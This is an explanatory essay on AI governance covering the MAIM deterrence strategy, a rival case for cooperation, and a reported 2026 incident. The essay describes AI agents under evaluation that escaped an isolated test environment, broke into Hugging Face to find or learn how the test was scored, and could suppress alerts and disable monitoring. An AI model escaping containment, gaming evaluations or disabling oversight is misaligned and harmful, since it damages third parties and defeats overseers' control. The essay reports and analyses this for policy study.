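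They expect threatened countries to respond with sabotage. A government might begin by spying on a rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training, then launch open cyberattacks on its data centers and, as a last resort, fire missiles at them. Because each side knows this, neither would rush to gain supremacy. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

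The mechanism fits the two-company game in the first section, where a player facing a careful rival gets 4 for being hasty and 3 for being careful. No authority can fine a superpower, but a rival can sabotage its project. If sabotage succeeds with probability p and a wrecked project is worth nothing, haste yields an average of 4(1 − p), so care becomes the better choice once p exceeds 25 percent. This calculation leaves out retaliation, the most worrying part of the mechanism.

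Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The others are nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI and the chips that run it away from terrorists, and competitiveness, which includes domestic chip factories and military use of AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang repeat many of the 2023 recommendations as nonproliferation measures, including customer screening, export controls, layered safeguards, clearer liability and mandatory government tests. They replace the general burden of proof on open release with a red line, under which countries would agree not to publish models as capable as an expert virologist. This is easier to test than a "minimal" risk of catastrophe. They also keep joint off-switches, as one way to make deterrence more stable.

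The largest change from the 2023 recommendations is that the 2025 strategy drops the joint international project modeled on CERN. It mentions a "CERN for AI" only as a less popular variant of a bid for monopoly, and directs most of its criticism at a purely American project. It also rejects a voluntary moratorium, on the grounds that militaries want the capabilities that would trigger a pause and that nobody could verify compliance.

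Hendrycks also reversed his positions on security and AI weapons. In 2023 he and his co-authors thought AI companies might eventually need better security than the best government agencies, because states could try to steal from them. By 2025 he and his new co-authors considered protection against a superpower implausible and aimed instead to stop terrorists and disloyal insiders. The 2023 paper treated AI weapons mainly as a danger, while the 2025 paper describes adopting them as "increasingly essential," although it still calls for meaningful human control.

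The concern about reckless leaders did not change. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A 10 percent chance of losing control of AI would be about 33,000 times that limit.

### The case for cooperation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that countries should not race but doubt that sabotage is a lasting solution. Huge data centers are the easiest targets, and better algorithms and chips will eventually make them unnecessary. Deterrence might therefore delay progress without stopping it. Stronger computer security could also make deterrence more dangerous. If hackers can no longer get in, missiles are the only threat left, and a government might fire them at a data center because of a mistaken report about what was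 inside.

Their alternative is an agreement with inspections and penalties such as economic sanctions. They argue that a race endangers even its winner and that a lead may not last, because rivals can steal or copy models. Cooperation also has benefits such as shared safety research. Their final table gives each country a score of 5 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

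With these payoffs, racing is the better choice only if the other country races. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 5q and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so restraint is better whenever q is above one third. Inspections help because they give each side a reason to believe that q is high. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of their payoffs matters, so the one-third threshold is just an illustration. The weak point is the payoff of 5 for mutual restraint, which they raised from 3 because they expect cooperation to reduce the dangers. They don't estimate how likely rivals are to cooperate.

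The two sides partly agree. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want inspections and don't expect the standoff to last forever, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might give diplomats time. They disagree mostly about whether an agreement needs the threat of force behind it. No government has yet tested either approach with advanced AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The proposals about company safety and liability were tested in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for answers to the test, whereas METR, an independent evaluator, concluded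 in August that they were mainly trying to learn how it was scored. In either case, the incident resembles the boat-racing program that collected points instead of finishing the race, but this time the damage reached another company.

The agents were experimental models, and the incident happened during testing, so a check just before release would have come too late. This supports the paper's recommendation that a developer make its safety case before training begins. Even SB 1047 had a gap here, because its security and shutdown duties began before training, but its ban on unreasonable risk did not apply to the "reasonable evaluation" of a model.

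California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames the company's internal culture. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later, which would mean that both isolation and monitoring failed.

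Defense in depth means combining several imperfect safeguards, which the paper pictures as stacked slices of Swiss cheese. It depends on AI agents rarely being able to disable the safeguards that contain them. Suppose each of two safeguards fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 percent of cases. If an agent that gets past one safeguard can also switch off the other, the figure is close to 10 percent. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, writes that California's complaint cites OpenAI's own October report that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

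The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, after disclosing only 27 to the public. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

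The suit rests on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which was written for AI. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. With two defendants, the state would have to prove 2,000 violations by each to reach $10 million. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations and an order to change OpenAI's practices, and these could matter much more.

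Under strict liability, Hugging Face could have sought compensation without proving carelessness. But compensation depends on the damage done, which was small compared with what hundreds of uncontrolled hacking agents might do. A company that paid only for five exposed datasets would have little financial reason to prevent the next escape. For near misses, inspections and court orders are better tools than damages.

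### Where the proposals stood in late 2026

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Limits on open release | No general ban in California or the EU; the EU's safety duties for the most powerful models also cover open-weight ones |
| Liability | No strict liability in SB 53; California is suing OpenAI under general laws |
| Shutdown powers | Lost with SB 1047; bills pending in Congress |
| International agreement | No treaty limits the development of advanced AI |
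| Joint international AI project | None exists; Hendrycks has stopped promoting one |
| Audits | SB 1047's yearly outside audits never took effect, and SB 53 has none |
| Security | A legal duty in the EU for the most powerful models |
| Share of staff on safety | No minimum in SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's AI Act |

A revised EU liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its maker pay for harm from defects regardless of fault. It will apply to products sold after December 9, 2026. A victim must still show that the product was defective, which may be hard with a model that nobody fully understands.

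Security remained well short of the paper's goal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a scale where level 5, the highest, means protection against the most determined states. They also noted that OpenAI had pledged 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the control of very capable AI, reportedly failed to deliver it, and disbanded the team in 2024. A required share of staff for safety work would be harder to abandon than a pledge, though a company could still relabel ordinary research as safety research, which the 2023 paper calls "safetywashing."

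The federal government relied on a voluntary White House review of new models. A voluntary review is weakest against careless developers, the paper's greatest concern. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown, as the race game would predict for companies that fear the race but would lose by leaving it on their own. The call is not binding, however, and a slowdown would also require the companies' rivals to take part. On November 12 a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).
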